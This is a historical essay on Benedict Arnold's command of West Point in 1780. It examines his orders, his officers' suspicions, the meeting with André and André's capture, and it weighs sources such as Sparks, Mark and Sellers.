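The log boom below the chain was supposed to take the first shock from a ship, but it was probably in poor condition for at least part of the war. According to the Hudson River Valley Institute, detailed supply records survive from its manufacture, but later it is mentioned mostly as a source of scrap iron, lying partly on the shore and partly in the water. This suggests long neglect, whereas Arnold was in command for less than eight weeks, and the institute's description does not connect the decay with him.

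A well-known story adds that Arnold removed a link from the great chain so that British ships could sail through. The story's earliest source remains unidentified. Sparks's outline of the surrender plan does not mention a missing link, and neither does Mark's account of Arnold's preparations. Sparks had the papers that Arnold left behind and a long narrative that Sir Henry Clinton signed nine days after André's death. He also used an earlier French book on the plot by François Barbé-Marbois, a diplomat who had been in America at the time.

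Parting the chain would have been odd. Workmen would have had to take the strain off it, separate it and hold the ends against the current, in full view of the batteries. Arnold could have called this a repair, so it was possible, but he would have taken a large risk for little gain. The plan Sparks describes relied on British troops landing and capturing the forts. After that, the British could have opened the chain whenever they liked, as they had done downstream in 1777.

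The story that Arnold sabotaged the chain cannot be accepted without an order, a date or an early witness. There is much better evidence that he claimed a heavy ship could break the chain. Later retellings may have turned that claim into an act of sabotage, but this is only a guess.

### Signals, guard boats and passes

On 11 September Arnold was at Dobbs Ferry, hoping to meet André. He had travelled down the river openly in his barge, and Washington was bound to hear of it, so Arnold wrote to him that day. Most of the letter dealt with other business of his command. He mentioned almost in passing that he had come to arrange signals in case the enemy came up the river, to give the guard boats further instructions, and to have a beacon placed on a hill about five miles below King's Ferry.

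Sparks correctly treats these reasons as cover for the journey, but they were also sound. A beacon would have given the fortress and the surrounding country more time to prepare. A loyal commander might have proposed one in the same words, and Washington had no obvious reason to object. To find one, he would have had to question why Arnold needed to make the trip in person.

It is less clear whether a beacon would have hurt the plot. It might have brought out the local militia, which Arnold did not want. But an early warning would also have given him the excuse he needed to send the garrison out, since his plan for the day of the attack began with a report that the British were coming. Sparks does not record whether anyone put the beacon up.

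Other instructions directly relaxed the guard, though only for a few people. By early September Arnold had told Colonel Elisha Sheldon, who commanded cavalry at the outposts, to expect a person from New York who might open a valuable channel of intelligence. Sheldon was to treat the visitor politely and send word to headquarters. Arnold later asked for an escort of two or three horsemen, and even suggested that Sheldon show his letters to General Parsons. In mid-September he also told Major Benjamin Tallmadge at North Castle that if a John Anderson turned up, he should send him to headquarters with two dragoons.

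Receiving such a visitor was a normal part of Arnold's intelligence work, and the escort was plausible because the road was dangerous. The escort also brought the visitor straight to Arnold, giving junior officers little chance to question him.

On the river, Arnold worked through Joshua Hett Smith, a lawyer who lived near Haverstraw. Howe had already used Smith to get news from New York and had recommended him. Arnold gave Smith written permission to pass the guards at any time. The quartermaster at Stony Point had orders to lend him a boat whenever he wanted one. Colonel James Livingston, who commanded at Verplanck's Point, told the guard boats not to stop Smith at night, believing that he was collecting intelligence for Arnold. Smith and the boat commanders agreed on the password "Congress".

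Sparks explains that the Americans put guard boats out whenever a British warship came up the river, partly to stop people travelling between the ship and the shore. Smith's exemption let him make that trip, so these orders did more damage than they first seem to. Howe had used Smith as an agent before, and an officer who knew that would have found the arrangement familiar.

Arnold's reasons did not fit together well. He had presented the visitor to Sheldon as a secret source for the Americans. The guard boats were told that Smith was gathering intelligence, while one of Smith's passes authorised him to carry private letters to a gentleman in New York under a flag of truce. The man he was to collect was aboard the *Vulture*, a British sloop of war, where a secret American informant would have taken an extraordinary risk by waiting for an American boat. Each officer had a reason that made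 sense for his own part, so only someone who saw several of the instructions together could have noticed the problem.

### The plan for the day of the attack

Arnold and André met in the early hours of 22 September and finished their business at Smith's house that morning. The British had already put troops aboard ships, supposedly for an expedition to the Chesapeake. The troops were to be ready to sail up the Hudson at short notice once André was back in New York.

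According to Sparks, the next step in the plan would come when news arrived that the British were approaching. Arnold would send parties from the garrison to the gorges in the hills and other distant points, supposedly to meet them. The parties would wait there while the British landed and marched to the fortress by other routes. Split into small groups that "could not act in force", the garrison would have to surrender without much of a fight.

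The orders would have sounded reasonable, because the Highlands had few roads and a commander who held the passes could delay a much larger force. A loyal general might well have sent some men forward, but he would have kept enough back to hold Fort Putnam, Fort Arnold and the redoubts, and made sure the forward parties could retreat to them. Under Arnold's plan, the forward parties would have been unable to help each other or get back in time. The redoubts would have been nearly empty and could not have delayed the British until Washington's army arrived.

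This would also have kept the 3,000 men available for capture. They could have stayed under his command and appeared in his returns until the last moment, when a few orders would have made them almost useless. He would not have needed to explain weeks of unusual detachments. An officer sent to hold a pass could not have known that the British would use a different one.

Artillery orders from the same period were more conventional. Major Sebastian Bauman, who commanded the guns at West Point, assigned the artillery companies to posts, and a copy of his orders was among the papers Arnold gave André. In the text printed by croton.news, one company was to go to Constitution Island and another to the South Battery. Twenty men under two officers were to man Redoubts 1 and 2, and the rest of their company was to go to Fort Arnold. Gunners from Fort Arnold would man the Chain Battery as needed, and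 the garrison's craftsmen were to gather at the fort for further orders.

Bauman was keeping a reserve at the centre rather than scattering the garrison. But his orders would not have saved West Point if the infantry had marched to the hills, because the river batteries had little protection from behind and 20 gunners could not have held two redoubts against a determined assault. With Bauman's orders, the British would also have known where to expect the gunners.

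It is hard to know how far to trust Sparks on the plan. He admits that the two men made their arrangements in secret and that the details never fully came out. He introduces part of the account with "it is understood" and names no source for the passage. A likely source is Sir Henry's long narrative from October 1780, which Sparks had. By then Arnold was in New York and could have explained everything to Sir Henry.

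Sparks also seems to have believed Sir Henry Clinton's official account. He writes that Clinton worked out only gradually, from hints in the letters, that his secret correspondent was Arnold. Clinton had told London that in September 1780 he still needed to make certain of this. But the correspondence that Van Doren published a century after Sparks wrote shows that André knew in May 1779 that he was dealing with Arnold.

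In another version, which Mark takes from a history published in 1852, Arnold was to put up a token resistance to a strong British landing and then surrender. The two accounts are compatible, since scattering the garrison would have given him an excuse to surrender. It is therefore credible that Arnold planned to make the place indefensible while appearing to defend it. The details about the gorges are plausible but second-hand.

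Any agreed plan also came late. In a letter that Sparks prints, Sir Henry said he wanted a meeting to settle how Arnold would hand over the forts and troops, because he would not risk his men in a possible trap. Arnold had no agreed plan in August, so any detachments he made then could only have been his own preparations, based on a guess about what the British would want.

On 27 September, soon after Arnold fled, Washington ordered the troops back to their posts in preparation for an attack, according to the catalogue entry for his *Letter from George Washington to Commanding Officer at West Point*.

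### Sorting the orders

The orders fall into three groups. The first covers decisions that Washington made himself or that real shortages forced. The second covers choices of Arnold's that can be defended, including the headquarters, the map, the beacon and his requests for help. The charge about woodcutters and outposts also belongs in this group unless the numbers show otherwise. His request for the names of Lafayette's spies, the exemption for Smith's boat, and the orders he planned to give during the attack make up the third group and are the hardest to explain innocently.

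The first two of these concerned who could cross the lines and what Arnold could learn about American spies, so an inspector who only counted soldiers and checked repairs would have missed them.

| Date in 1780 | Order or request | Reason given | Effect on the defence | Would a loyal commander have done it? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington's decision or real shortage** | | | | | |
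| June to September | Washington plans on a small garrison | The main army covers the post | Few men to spare | Yes; it was not Arnold's choice | Sparks |
| After late August | Washington dismisses northern militia | To save supplies | Fewer men available; number at West Point unclear | Yes; he would have had to comply | University of Virginia Press |
| **Arnold's choice, but defensible** | | | | | |
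| Early August | Headquarters at Robinson's House | None recorded | Puts the commander across the river from the forts | Yes; his predecessor did | Mark |
| Early August | Asks Washington for a map | None recorded | None | Yes | Mark |
| Undated | Work parties and detachments | Ordinary garrison needs | Fewer men near the redoubts; numbers not given | Probably, within limits | Mark |
| 22 August | Writes to Governor Clinton about repairs | The works need repair | No direct effect known | Yes | The Henry Ford |
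| 23 August | Writes to Greene about money | The army's grievances | None | Yes | SNAC |
| 11 September | Proposes signals, a beacon and new instructions for guard boats | Early warning | Stronger, if carried out | Yes, though perhaps without the journey | Sparks |
| September | Tells Sheldon and Tallmadge to let a visitor through, with an escort of two or three horsemen | Intelligence from New York | Opens the lines to one man | Yes, for a genuine agent | Sparks |
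| **Hard to explain innocently** | | | | | |
| Early August | Asks Lafayette for his spies' names | Faster reports | None; Lafayette refuses | Unlikely; he could have forwarded sealed reports | Sparks |
| By 21 September | Has the guard boats let Smith pass at night | Intelligence | Allows contact with a British warship | Possibly for an agent, but not for this errand | Sparks |
| Planned, never issued | Send the garrison to distant passes in small parties | To meet the enemy | Leaves the works almost empty | No, not without a reserve and a line of retreat | Sparks |

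## What his officers and superiors noticed

During Arnold's seven weeks in command, Colonel John Lamb objected to the way he used the garrison, and Arnold's aides quarrelled with Joshua Hett Smith. The officers at Arnold's dinner table also advised him against a meeting proposed in a letter from a British warship. Yet neither Mark nor Sellers (1930), in *Benedict Arnold The Proud Warrior*, names anyone who warned Washington that Arnold might be disloyal. Mark writes that some people questioned Arnold's patriotism from the moment he arrived, but does not identify them or describe anything they did about it.

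### Colonel Lamb's complaint

Lamb had served with Arnold at the siege of Quebec and was seriously wounded there. The full title of Isaac Leake's *Memoir of the life and times of General John Lamb* (1857) describes him as commander of the post at West Point when Arnold defected. Arnold ran the wider district from Robinson's House, across the river, so it was probably Lamb who had to man the forts with the soldiers who remained after others went out on work parties and detachments.

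Mark, relying on Leake's book, writes that Lamb told his superior the garrison was weak and lacked security. Mark does not name the superior, but Lamb's immediate superior was Arnold. According to Americana Corner, Lamb questioned Arnold directly about the work details Arnold had ordered, and Arnold "held fast".

Neither account quotes Lamb's complaint or dates it, so it shows only that an experienced officer thought the garrison was too weak and told his commander. If Lamb complained in the first days of August, he might only have been objecting to the usual trouble of finding woodcutters. The complaint would be much stronger evidence that Arnold was deliberately weakening West Point if Lamb made it in mid-September, after Arnold had accepted the British terms, and gave figures for the missing men.

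Lamb could have bypassed Arnold and written to Washington, since the title of Leake's book mentions their correspondence. But a letter about the weakness of West Point would have told Washington little that was new. Arnold was already complaining about it and, according to Sellers, pressing Timothy Pickering, the army's quartermaster general, for powder and other supplies. Lamb's letter would have seemed to support Arnold's requests. To raise an alarm, Lamb would have had to argue that Arnold was deliberately causing part of the shortage, and he had no obvious way to prove it.

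Arnold also had answers ready for tactical questions. In Sellers's account, when an officer asked whether the garrison should meet an attack at the works or in the defiles, the narrow passes through the hills, Arnold said he would strike the enemy in the defiles. He presented the scattering of the garrison as preparation for battle, arranged signals so that the separated troops could cooperate, and announced that Washington expected an assault. The announcement was easy to believe because Washington had feared one in June.

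This exchange lends some support to the claim that Arnold planned to send the garrison into the hills on the day of the attack, but Sellers names neither the officer nor a source. He also repeats the doubtful story of the missing chain link without naming a witness. In his account, nobody objects to the missing link, although Lamb was plainly willing to speak up.

### The aides and Joshua Hett Smith

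Lieutenant Colonel Richard Varick became Arnold's military secretary on 14 August 1780, according to Mount Vernon's *Richard Varick*. Arnold had promised him light duties at "a quiet post". The other aide, Major David Franks, escorted Peggy Arnold and her baby to headquarters early in September. Both men belonged to Arnold's household and ate at his table, so they saw much more of his visitors than Lamb did.

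The visitor they disliked was Smith, the lawyer Arnold was using as his go-between. According to Sellers, they objected to his reputation as a Tory, or Loyalist, and to his impudent manner. Mark adds that they thought he was a bad influence who fed Arnold's greed. Lamb also suspected Smith's politics and wanted nothing to do with him. But Smith's record did not settle whether he was a Loyalist, since he had been an early member of the New York Sons of Liberty, who had organised resistance to British policy before the war, and Howe had recommended him.

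The dislike turned into an open quarrel at dinner on 23 September. Sellers recounts that the butter ran out and Arnold sent for some oil he had bought in Philadelphia, saying it had cost him eighty dollars. Smith replied that he meant eighty pence, because a dollar was worth no more than a penny. He was presumably mocking the American paper currency, which had lost most of its value. Varick, who had sat down determined to insult Smith, coldly contradicted him, and Franks joined in. Peggy Arnold saw her husband growing angry and begged them to drop the subject. After dinner Varick told Lamb that he meant to insult Smith at every opportunity and drive him from the house if he could.

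The aides were right to distrust Smith, but they thought he was leading Arnold astray, when Arnold was using him to reach the British. Driving Smith away earlier in September would have deprived Arnold of a useful helper and might have disrupted the plot. By the 23rd it was too late, because Arnold had already met André and given him the papers.

Smith's court-martial, whose records Sparks describes in the preface to his biography of Arnold, lasted nearly a month and heard numerous witnesses. It did not establish how much Smith knew, and the prosecution failed to prove that he had been Arnold's accomplice. The aides had far less evidence than the court, so it is not surprising that they thought Smith was only a Tory and a bad companion.

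### The inquiry into Varick

After Arnold fled, Washington arrested Varick as a precaution. Arnold had tried to protect his staff in a letter from the *Vulture*, but he had little credibility by then. In the letter, which Sellers prints, he vouched for Varick and Franks and also for Smith, who had fetched André from that same ship. He claimed only that the three men knew of no dealings that they "had reason to believe were injurious to the public". That could be true even if they knew about a good deal of private business.

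On 5 October, a New York board that investigated Loyalists also considered a letter Varick had written to Philip Van Rensselaer, according to croton.news.

In a letter quoted in Knowlton's *Properly Arranged and So Correctly Recorded*, Varick reminded Washington that he had been promised a court of inquiry, and wrote that his happiness in life depended on "a fair & unblemished reputation". He also asked that the court examine his whole military career. Washington refused to extend the inquiry that far, but ordered Major General William Heath to hold it. The court met at West Point on 2 November, as The Huntington's *Proceedings of a Court of Enquiry held at West Point* records, and unanimously found that Varick had taken no part in the treason.

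The verdict does not establish how much Varick had suspected, and he had a strong interest in how the court saw his suspicions. He would look like a fool or an accomplice if he seemed to have noticed nothing, but if he admitted suspecting treason, he would have to explain why he had not reported it. Whether he was innocent or guilty, his safest position was that he had disliked Smith, worried about Arnold's greed and never imagined anything worse.

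The quarrel at dinner is the best reason to believe Varick. It happened in front of Lamb and other guests two days before Arnold fled, so Varick could not have invented his hostility to Smith after the plot was discovered. Lamb had his own reasons for telling the story, since he had also served under Arnold and seen a good deal of him, but several people are unlikely to have made up an argument over the price of oil together. It is therefore safe to conclude that the aides already distrusted Smith before the discovery. The quarrel is much weaker evidence of what they thought about Arnold.

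A transcript that Abraham Tomlinson made in 1856 has omissions and variations, according to SNAC's *Proceedings of a court of inquiry held at West Point*, so people may have said things in court that it leaves out.

According to Sellers, Peggy Arnold became hysterical on 25 September and cried that her husband had gone forever. Somebody had seen his barge heading down the river, and the aides Varick and Franks took the doctor aside and whispered that Arnold might have gone to the enemy. According to Mount Vernon, Varick was sick in bed that day, so he must have got up if Sellers's account is accurate. The two aides evidently thought treason was possible, and they came to suspect it within hours, once they had a fact that private trading could not easily explain.

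### Why greed seemed a sufficient explanation

Arnold had earned his reputation for shady dealing. In Philadelphia he had lived far beyond his means, and people had wondered where the money came from. According to the archive's notes to *Letter from George Washington to John Jay Regarding Benedict Arnold's Court Martial*, the court-martial of 1780 dismissed the most serious charges against him, but his convictions over the pass and the army wagons stood.

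Sellers writes that Arnold had asked the French minister, the Chevalier de la Luzerne, for a loan before he took over West Point. Luzerne was already paying a pension to another American general, John Sullivan, but politely turned Arnold down. At West Point, Arnold was exchanging his paper money for coin. General Anthony Wayne later wrote of the "dirty, dirty acts" by which Arnold had supported himself in his last months on the American side.

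Illicit trade would have explained most of what an observer could see of Smith's errands, since a trader dealing secretly with New York would also need a go-between, passes, private letters and a boat at night. Arnold's record made this explanation more likely, because an irregular pass resembled the offence of which the court had already convicted him. Exchanging paper money for coin fitted too, and any sensible person holding dollars had reason to do it. An aide who believed Arnold was a greedy general with a disreputable friend would try to get rid of the friend and keep the matter quiet, and Varick did set out to get rid of Smith.

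Neither Mark nor Sellers quotes an aide who admitted to reasoning this way. The claim that suspicion of profiteering stopped the aides from looking further is an inference from what they suspected and what they did. It is a good inference, but their dislike of Smith alone could explain much of their behaviour.

The evidence is firmer for General Parsons, who took Arnold's disguised letter of 30 August for ordinary business correspondence. It was full of remarks such as "A speculation at this time might be easily made to advantage with ready money." Arnold had signed it "Gustavus", so Parsons may not have connected it with him at all, but he lost interest once he thought it was about merchants making money. Princeton holds a copy that Washington's secretary, Robert Harrison, certified on 17 October for the Varick inquiry, by which time everyone involved knew what the letter really meant.

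### The officers on the lines and the river

Colonel Sheldon and Major Tallmadge had less reason than the aides to be suspicious. Arnold had told them that a visitor might arrive from New York with intelligence, so they would have taken a stranger who asked for the general to be the expected visitor and known what to do with him.

The arrangement also put Sheldon at risk, though he was an honest officer following Arnold's instructions. When Washington sent Congress the record of André's hearing, he pointed out a note at the foot of the sixth page meant to protect Sheldon. One of the letters was addressed to Sheldon, and without the note a reader might have thought he was in on the plot.

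Tallmadge wrote his account of the war, published in 1858 as *Memoir of Colonel Benjamin Tallmadge*, at his children's request, according to his son's preface. Because he wrote it for his family and already knew how the plot had ended, it is weak evidence of what he suspected beforehand. The order Arnold sent him in mid-September is better evidence of what he knew at the time. It gave him a name, John Anderson, and an innocent reason to let the man through.

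Colonel James Livingston, at Verplanck's Point, was worried about the *Vulture*, a sloop that kept coming and going in the river near his post. He asked Arnold for two heavy guns, confident that he could sink her, but Arnold made evasive excuses and refused. Livingston hauled a four-pounder, a small cannon, to a nearby point and opened fire at daylight on 22 September, forcing the ship to move.

Livingston had noticed a real threat from the *Vulture* and sensibly asked for two heavy guns. Arnold gave him a poor answer, but guns were scarce, and a commander might have had better uses for them. Livingston solved the problem himself and apparently did not ask why Arnold had refused. He had also let Smith past the guard boats at night, but he does not seem to have connected the two matters, though both concerned the *Vulture*.

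The engineer, Major Villefranche, should have been able to tell whether work on the fortifications was slowing down. Mark believes it was, but mentions no protest from Villefranche. Villefranche may have seen nothing wrong, or he may have blamed the shortage of men and materials, a plausible explanation at almost any American post that summer.

### What Arnold told Washington

Arnold could not hide some of his contacts with the British, so he reported them himself. On his way down the river to meet André, he slept at Smith's house on 10 September. When he went on, British gunboats, whose crews had no orders about him, opened fire and drove him back. According to the account that croton.news reprints, he wrote to Washington about signals and a beacon to guard against questions about his motives. If anyone else mentioned the journey, Washington would already have an explanation for it.

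A week later Arnold needed another explanation, this time for a letter that arrived under a flag of truce during a dinner at Robinson's House. Lamb, the Smiths and Arnold's aides were at the dinner, which Mark dates to 17 September. The letter came from Beverley Robinson, the Loyalist colonel who owned the house. He was aboard the *Vulture* and asked for a confidential interview about his confiscated property. The property was a pretext, and Robinson was one of the few people in New York who knew about the plot.

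Lamb and the other officers objected at once that a dispute about property was a matter for Congress. According to Sellers, Lamb urged Arnold to refuse all but the most necessary communication with the enemy. Arnold did not argue and said he would consult Washington.

He did so the next day, when Washington crossed the Hudson on his way to Hartford. Mark notes that historians disagree about whether Arnold showed the letter at Smith's house, during the crossing or at Peekskill that night. Sellers places the conversation on the ferry and reports that Washington firmly advised Arnold not to meet an enemy envoy in person.

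Washington's answer ruled out an open meeting under a flag of truce. But several officers had seen Robinson's letter arrive, so it would have been dangerous for Arnold to conceal it. By asking, he showed Washington that he was willing to take advice. Washington's reply also gave him, without Washington knowing it, a legitimate reason to write to the *Vulture*. Mark writes that on the following morning Arnold sent Robinson the official refusal and enclosed two secret letters, one for Robinson and one for André. In them he arranged the meeting, promising to send someone to the ship on the night of the 20th.

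During the crossing, Sellers writes, Washington was looking at the *Vulture* through a telescope when Lafayette remarked that since Arnold had a correspondence with the enemy, he should find out what had become of Guichen, a French admiral. Arnold stared in confusion and angrily demanded to know what Lafayette meant. Then he recovered, and nobody pursued the matter. Lafayette was evidently joking about the flag of truce. Arnold had earlier asked him for the names of his spies, but Lafayette does not seem to have connected that strange request with this outburst.

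Retellings may have embellished the scene on the ferry. Sellers cites no source for the dialogue, and people who later learned of the treason had reason to remember Arnold looking guilty. The same caution applies to Sellers's report that one of Washington's aides saw Arnold's face change in July, when Washington offered him command of the left wing of the army.

On the day Arnold fled, Washington still trusted him. In *Washington's Reports*, he told Congress that he reached Robinson's House at about noon on 25 September and found Arnold gone, supposedly across the river to West Point. Washington crossed to inspect the post and learned that Arnold had not been there all day. When he returned to the house, Arnold was still missing. Washington mentions no suspicion before he describes the packet from Lieutenant Colonel Jameson, which contained the captured papers.

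### Why nobody raised the alarm

Arnold had earned Washington's trust in battle, which explains much of Washington's behaviour. Washington had wanted him for one of the best commands in the army, so he had little reason to search Arnold's letters for hidden motives. Lamb admired Arnold too. Sellers recounts that after the treason, Lamb replied to a courtesy from Arnold by offering to walk barefoot to see him hanged. Yet when an officer at the mess table attributed Arnold's courage to drink, Lamb told him, "drunk or sober, you will never be an Arnold".

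But some officers neither liked nor trusted Arnold, and they raised no alarm. Sellers places Colonel Moses Hazen, an old enemy of Arnold's, at West Point that summer, and writes that Wayne had no great liking for Arnold. After the plot was discovered, Wayne felt that he had been forewarned, the politicians Samuel Adams and James Lovell talked at length about their earlier suspicions, and people in Arnold's home towns insisted that they were not surprised. Such claims were easy to make in hindsight. They also show that distrust of Arnold was fairly common, at least by then, and that people who had distrusted him before September had suspected him of dishonesty rather than treason.

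Officers challenged Arnold openly despite his rank. Lamb argued with him in front of guests, Varick insulted Arnold's friend at Arnold's own table, and Livingston found a way around Arnold's refusal. Rank had more effect on where officers took their complaints. Lamb and Livingston both took theirs to Arnold, who could reject them without explaining himself to anyone else. Even when Jameson had "John Anderson" in custody, he reported the capture to Arnold.

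Arnold's authority did silence people with less protection. Two of Smith's tenants, Samuel Colquhoun and his brother, rowed the boat that fetched André. They were uneasy about the trip and tried to refuse, but Mark writes that Arnold threatened them with punishment until they gave in. They saw more of the plot than any officer in the garrison but had no obvious person to tell.

The evidence that knowledge was divided among these men is stronger. From 10 September Parsons had a letter addressed to a John Anderson. A few days later Tallmadge had orders to receive a John Anderson and send him to headquarters. Livingston knew that Smith could pass the guard boats, the aides knew that Smith was constantly at the house, and Washington knew that someone aboard the *Vulture* wanted to meet Arnold. None of these facts was damning by itself. If Parsons and Tallmadge had compared names, they could have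 asked why a secret American informant was also receiving letters about speculation that sounded coded. But no one had a reason to put the two men's information together. Arnold had even suggested that Sheldon show Parsons the letters about the visitor, either because he was confident or because he was bluffing.

Lamb's complaint led nowhere because every post lacked men and supplies, so a weak garrison was no evidence of disloyalty. Shortages cannot explain why the aides and the officers on the lines kept quiet about Smith and the visitor, since those suspicions had nothing to do with troop numbers. The explanation that each man knew only part of what was happening, and could easily attribute it to greed, fits the record much better.

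It is harder to judge how much difference an independent inspector would have made. The army had used outside inspectors before: Duportail had given Washington a report on Constitution Island in 1778. While Arnold commanded West Point, Washington learned about it mainly from him. Washington was at King's Ferry on 18 September but went on to Peekskill and Hartford, and did not inspect the works until the 25th. An inspector who arrived earlier might have found unfinished walls and too few men, but Arnold had been reporting both for weeks. The inspector would have been more useful if he had also spoken privately to the officers. Lamb could have told him about the work parties, Livingston about the guns and Varick about Smith, without having to accuse Arnold of treason.

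## The meeting with André and the discovery, 10 to 25 September

Arnold could weaken West Point by giving orders, but he needed British troops to come and take it. Sir Henry Clinton feared a trap and would not send them up the Hudson until an officer he trusted had met Arnold and agreed on a plan. Clinton may also have wanted proof that the letters came from Arnold, since they arrived through couriers, in cipher or under false names, and another American officer could have written them.

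Meeting a British officer was far more dangerous for Arnold than issuing his daily orders. He could send men to cut firewood without explaining himself to anyone outside the garrison, but for the meeting he needed a boat, a crew, a house and sentries who would let a stranger through, and he had to give everyone involved a reason.

### The failed meeting at Dobbs Ferry

André nearly spoiled the first attempt to meet. On 7 September, Sparks recounts, he wrote to Colonel Sheldon as "John Anderson" that he hoped to come to Dobbs Ferry under a flag of truce at noon on the 11th. If he could not come, the officer commanding the escort would speak for him. Sheldon was expecting a secret informant but had never heard the name, and an informant slipping out of New York was unlikely to bring a British escort. He passed the letter to Arnold, who replied that he had been forced to write cautiously himself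 and had signed his own letter "Gustavus" in case the enemy intercepted it. Sheldon now knew both names on the disguised letter that reached General Parsons on 10 September.

On 11 September, British gunboats fired on Arnold and nearly captured him. Sparks thinks that either someone forgot to withdraw them or the British expected Arnold to come under a flag of truce, which he apparently did not. He landed on the west bank and stayed at the ferry until night. André and Beverley Robinson were nearby, on the other bank or aboard a vessel, and returned to New York without seeing him.

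Two days later Arnold wrote to André again and warned him to say less to Sheldon. "I have no confidant," he wrote. "I have made one too many already." He said he would send someone to Dobbs Ferry on the night of the 20th and that André should come in disguise.

Clinton let André go but told him to keep his uniform on, stay out of American posts and carry no papers. Emerging Revolutionary War's *Major John Van Dyk, and the Bones of Major John André* quotes André's later testimony about the first two of these orders. André expected Arnold to come out to the *Vulture*, where they could have met without breaking any of the orders.

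### The landing on the night of 21 September

André boarded the *Vulture* on the evening of 20 September and waited all night, but nobody came. Smith had probably failed to find a crew. His tenant Samuel Colquhoun had refused to row because he feared the guard boats would arrest him. The next morning André wrote to Clinton that this was his second trip without an obvious purpose, and that a third would certainly make people suspicious. He decided to stay aboard and pretend to be ill.

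André still had to let Arnold know where he was. The day before, someone at Teller's Point had shown a white flag, and when the *Vulture* sent a boat, armed Americans in hiding fired on it. The ship's captain could therefore send the Americans a written protest under a flag of truce, and André used it to reach Arnold. He wrote it out and countersigned it as secretary, under the name "John Anderson". Arnold came down to Verplanck's Point that day, saw the letter and recognised the handwriting.

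That evening Arnold had to find the crew himself. Colquhoun said he was too tired, having ridden all night with a message from Smith. He could not see why they had to go at night, and offered to go in daylight with a flag instead. He and his brother agreed only when Arnold threatened to arrest them as disloyal. Arnold also promised each of them fifty pounds of flour, which they never received.

Smith's party set off after eleven with muffled oars. Smith later said he had expected to fetch Robinson. But Robinson pleaded ill health and introduced André as "Mr Anderson", whose blue greatcoat hid his uniform. The captain offered an armed boat to tow them, but Smith and André declined. They landed about six miles below Stony Point, at the foot of a mountain called the Long Clove, where Arnold was waiting among the trees.

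The two men talked until Smith came to warn them that it would soon be light. Mark finds it puzzling that they had not finished, since Clinton knew the ground and already had plenty of intelligence from Arnold. They may still have been negotiating Arnold's payment. Arnold had evidently planned for a long discussion, because he had brought a spare horse and persuaded Smith to move his family out of the house. André rode off with Arnold in the dark. When a sentry challenged them, André realised he was inside the American lines.

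Smith claimed that Arnold had begged him and the boatmen to take André back that night, but the Colquhouns' testimony does not support this. One said that Smith never mentioned going back, and the other said that Smith asked but did not press him. Sparks concludes, reasonably, that Arnold and André needed more time.

### A day at Smith's house

They had just reached the house when Colonel Livingston's gun opened fire on the *Vulture*. Lamb had sent Livingston the ammunition with a letter calling the plan a "waste of powder". But Mark writes that the gunners hit the hull six times, and the captain moved the ship downriver while André watched from an upstairs window.

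After breakfast the two men finished their business. Arnold gave André six papers about the fortress and had him put them between his stockings and his feet. In a statement that Sparks prints, André said he had meant to tie them to a stone once he was in the boat, so he could sink them if necessary. He evidently still expected to leave by water. Arnold wrote one pass for a boat and two for the road to White Plains, and left before ten. One road pass was for Smith, and the other let "Mr. John Anderson" go through the guards alone.

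At dusk Smith refused to take the boat out, although the *Vulture*'s return to its old position had made the trip possible. He blamed an ague, a fever with shivering fits, but was willing to ride for several hours that night. Sparks guesses that the morning's gunfire had frightened him, and Smith never gave a better explanation.

A British uniform would have caused trouble on the road, so Smith lent André one of his own coats. Arnold had told Smith that André was a civilian named Anderson who had borrowed an officer's coat out of vanity. After his arrest, Smith mentioned the "British uniform Coat" to his brother in *Letter written by Joshua Smith, 1780*. By the time they set out, André had disobeyed all three of Clinton's instructions. A week later, in *John André Letter to Henry Clinton, September 29, 1780*, André assured Clinton that he had never thought his orders required him to run these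 risks.

### The ride to Tarrytown

Smith was cheerful on the way to King's Ferry and stopped to share a bowl of punch with some idlers. After crossing the river, he called at Livingston's tent, turned down supper and agreed to carry a letter to Arnold. André rode ahead and said little.

Between eight and nine that evening a patrol stopped Smith and André about eight miles from Verplanck's Point. Its commander, Captain Boyd, asked where they would spend the night. Smith named the houses of two officers, and Boyd replied that one was away and the other had moved. Boyd insisted on seeing the pass and took them to a nearby house to find a light. The pass was genuine, but he drew Smith aside to ask why they were travelling such a dangerous road in the dark. Smith said they were collecting intelligence for Arnold.

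The country ahead was a strip nearly thirty miles deep between the two armies. Cow-boys, mostly Loyalist refugees, stole cattle there and drove them to New York. Other gangs, the Skinners, claimed to support the American side but robbed everyone. Boyd said the Cow-boys, or "Lower Party", were out, especially on the Tarrytown road. André wanted to go on, but Smith lost his nerve, and they shared a bed in a farmhouse that night.

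Mark says that a second militia post stopped André and Smith the next morning and accepted Arnold's pass, while Sparks says that nobody stopped them before breakfast. Mark also quotes a story, published in 1882, that André met Colonel Samuel Webb, an American officer he knew, who stared at him and rode on. Smith turned back before reaching Pine's Bridge, dined at Arnold's headquarters that day and reported that André was safely on his way.

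Once alone, André left the route to White Plains and took the Tarrytown road. Sparks suggests that Boyd's warning about the Lower Party encouraged this choice, because a British officer could expect them to help him.

### The capture

Between nine and ten on the morning of 23 September, John Paulding, David Williams and Isaac Van Wart were hiding in bushes beside the road just north of Tarrytown, while four companions watched from a hill. Eleven days later, at Smith's trial, Paulding and Williams described what happened that morning, and Sparks prints their testimony.

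Paulding and his companions had been there for about an hour and a half and had let several people they knew go by. Then André appeared, a well-dressed stranger in boots, and Paulding stepped out and pointed his musket at him. André said he hoped they belonged to "our party", and when Paulding asked which party, he answered, "The Lower Party." Paulding said he did. According to Mark, Paulding was wearing a green coat like those of the German riflemen who served with the British, which he had got after escaping from a New York prison. André then said he was a British officer on particular business and pulled out his watch to prove it.

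Paulding ordered André to dismount. André gave a kind of laugh, produced Arnold's pass and said he was going to Dobbs Ferry to get intelligence for the general. Paulding testified that he would have let André go because of the pass if André had not already called himself a British officer. Alexander Hamilton, one of Washington's aides, also thought André should have shown the pass at once, and wrote in a letter quoted in Christie's *Benedict Arnold's Treason* that André's "presence of mind forsook him".

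The men took André into the bushes and searched his clothes, then one of his boots, and found nothing. Then they noticed something in his stocking. Each stocking held three papers. Paulding looked at the first three and said that André was a spy.

Williams asked André what he would give them to let him go. André offered his horse, saddle, bridle, watch and a hundred guineas, and then any amount of money or goods. Paulding answered that ten thousand guineas would not be enough. The men took André to the nearest army post, at North Castle.

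### Whether the captors were robbers

In 1817 Paulding asked Congress for a larger pension, and Tallmadge, by then a congressman, objected. He repeated what André had told him, that the men had stopped André to rob him, found the papers while looking for plunder, and refused his bribe because they hoped for a bigger reward. Van Wart swore that they had acted out of duty and never considered the bribe. Sixteen old comrades signed a statement supporting him.

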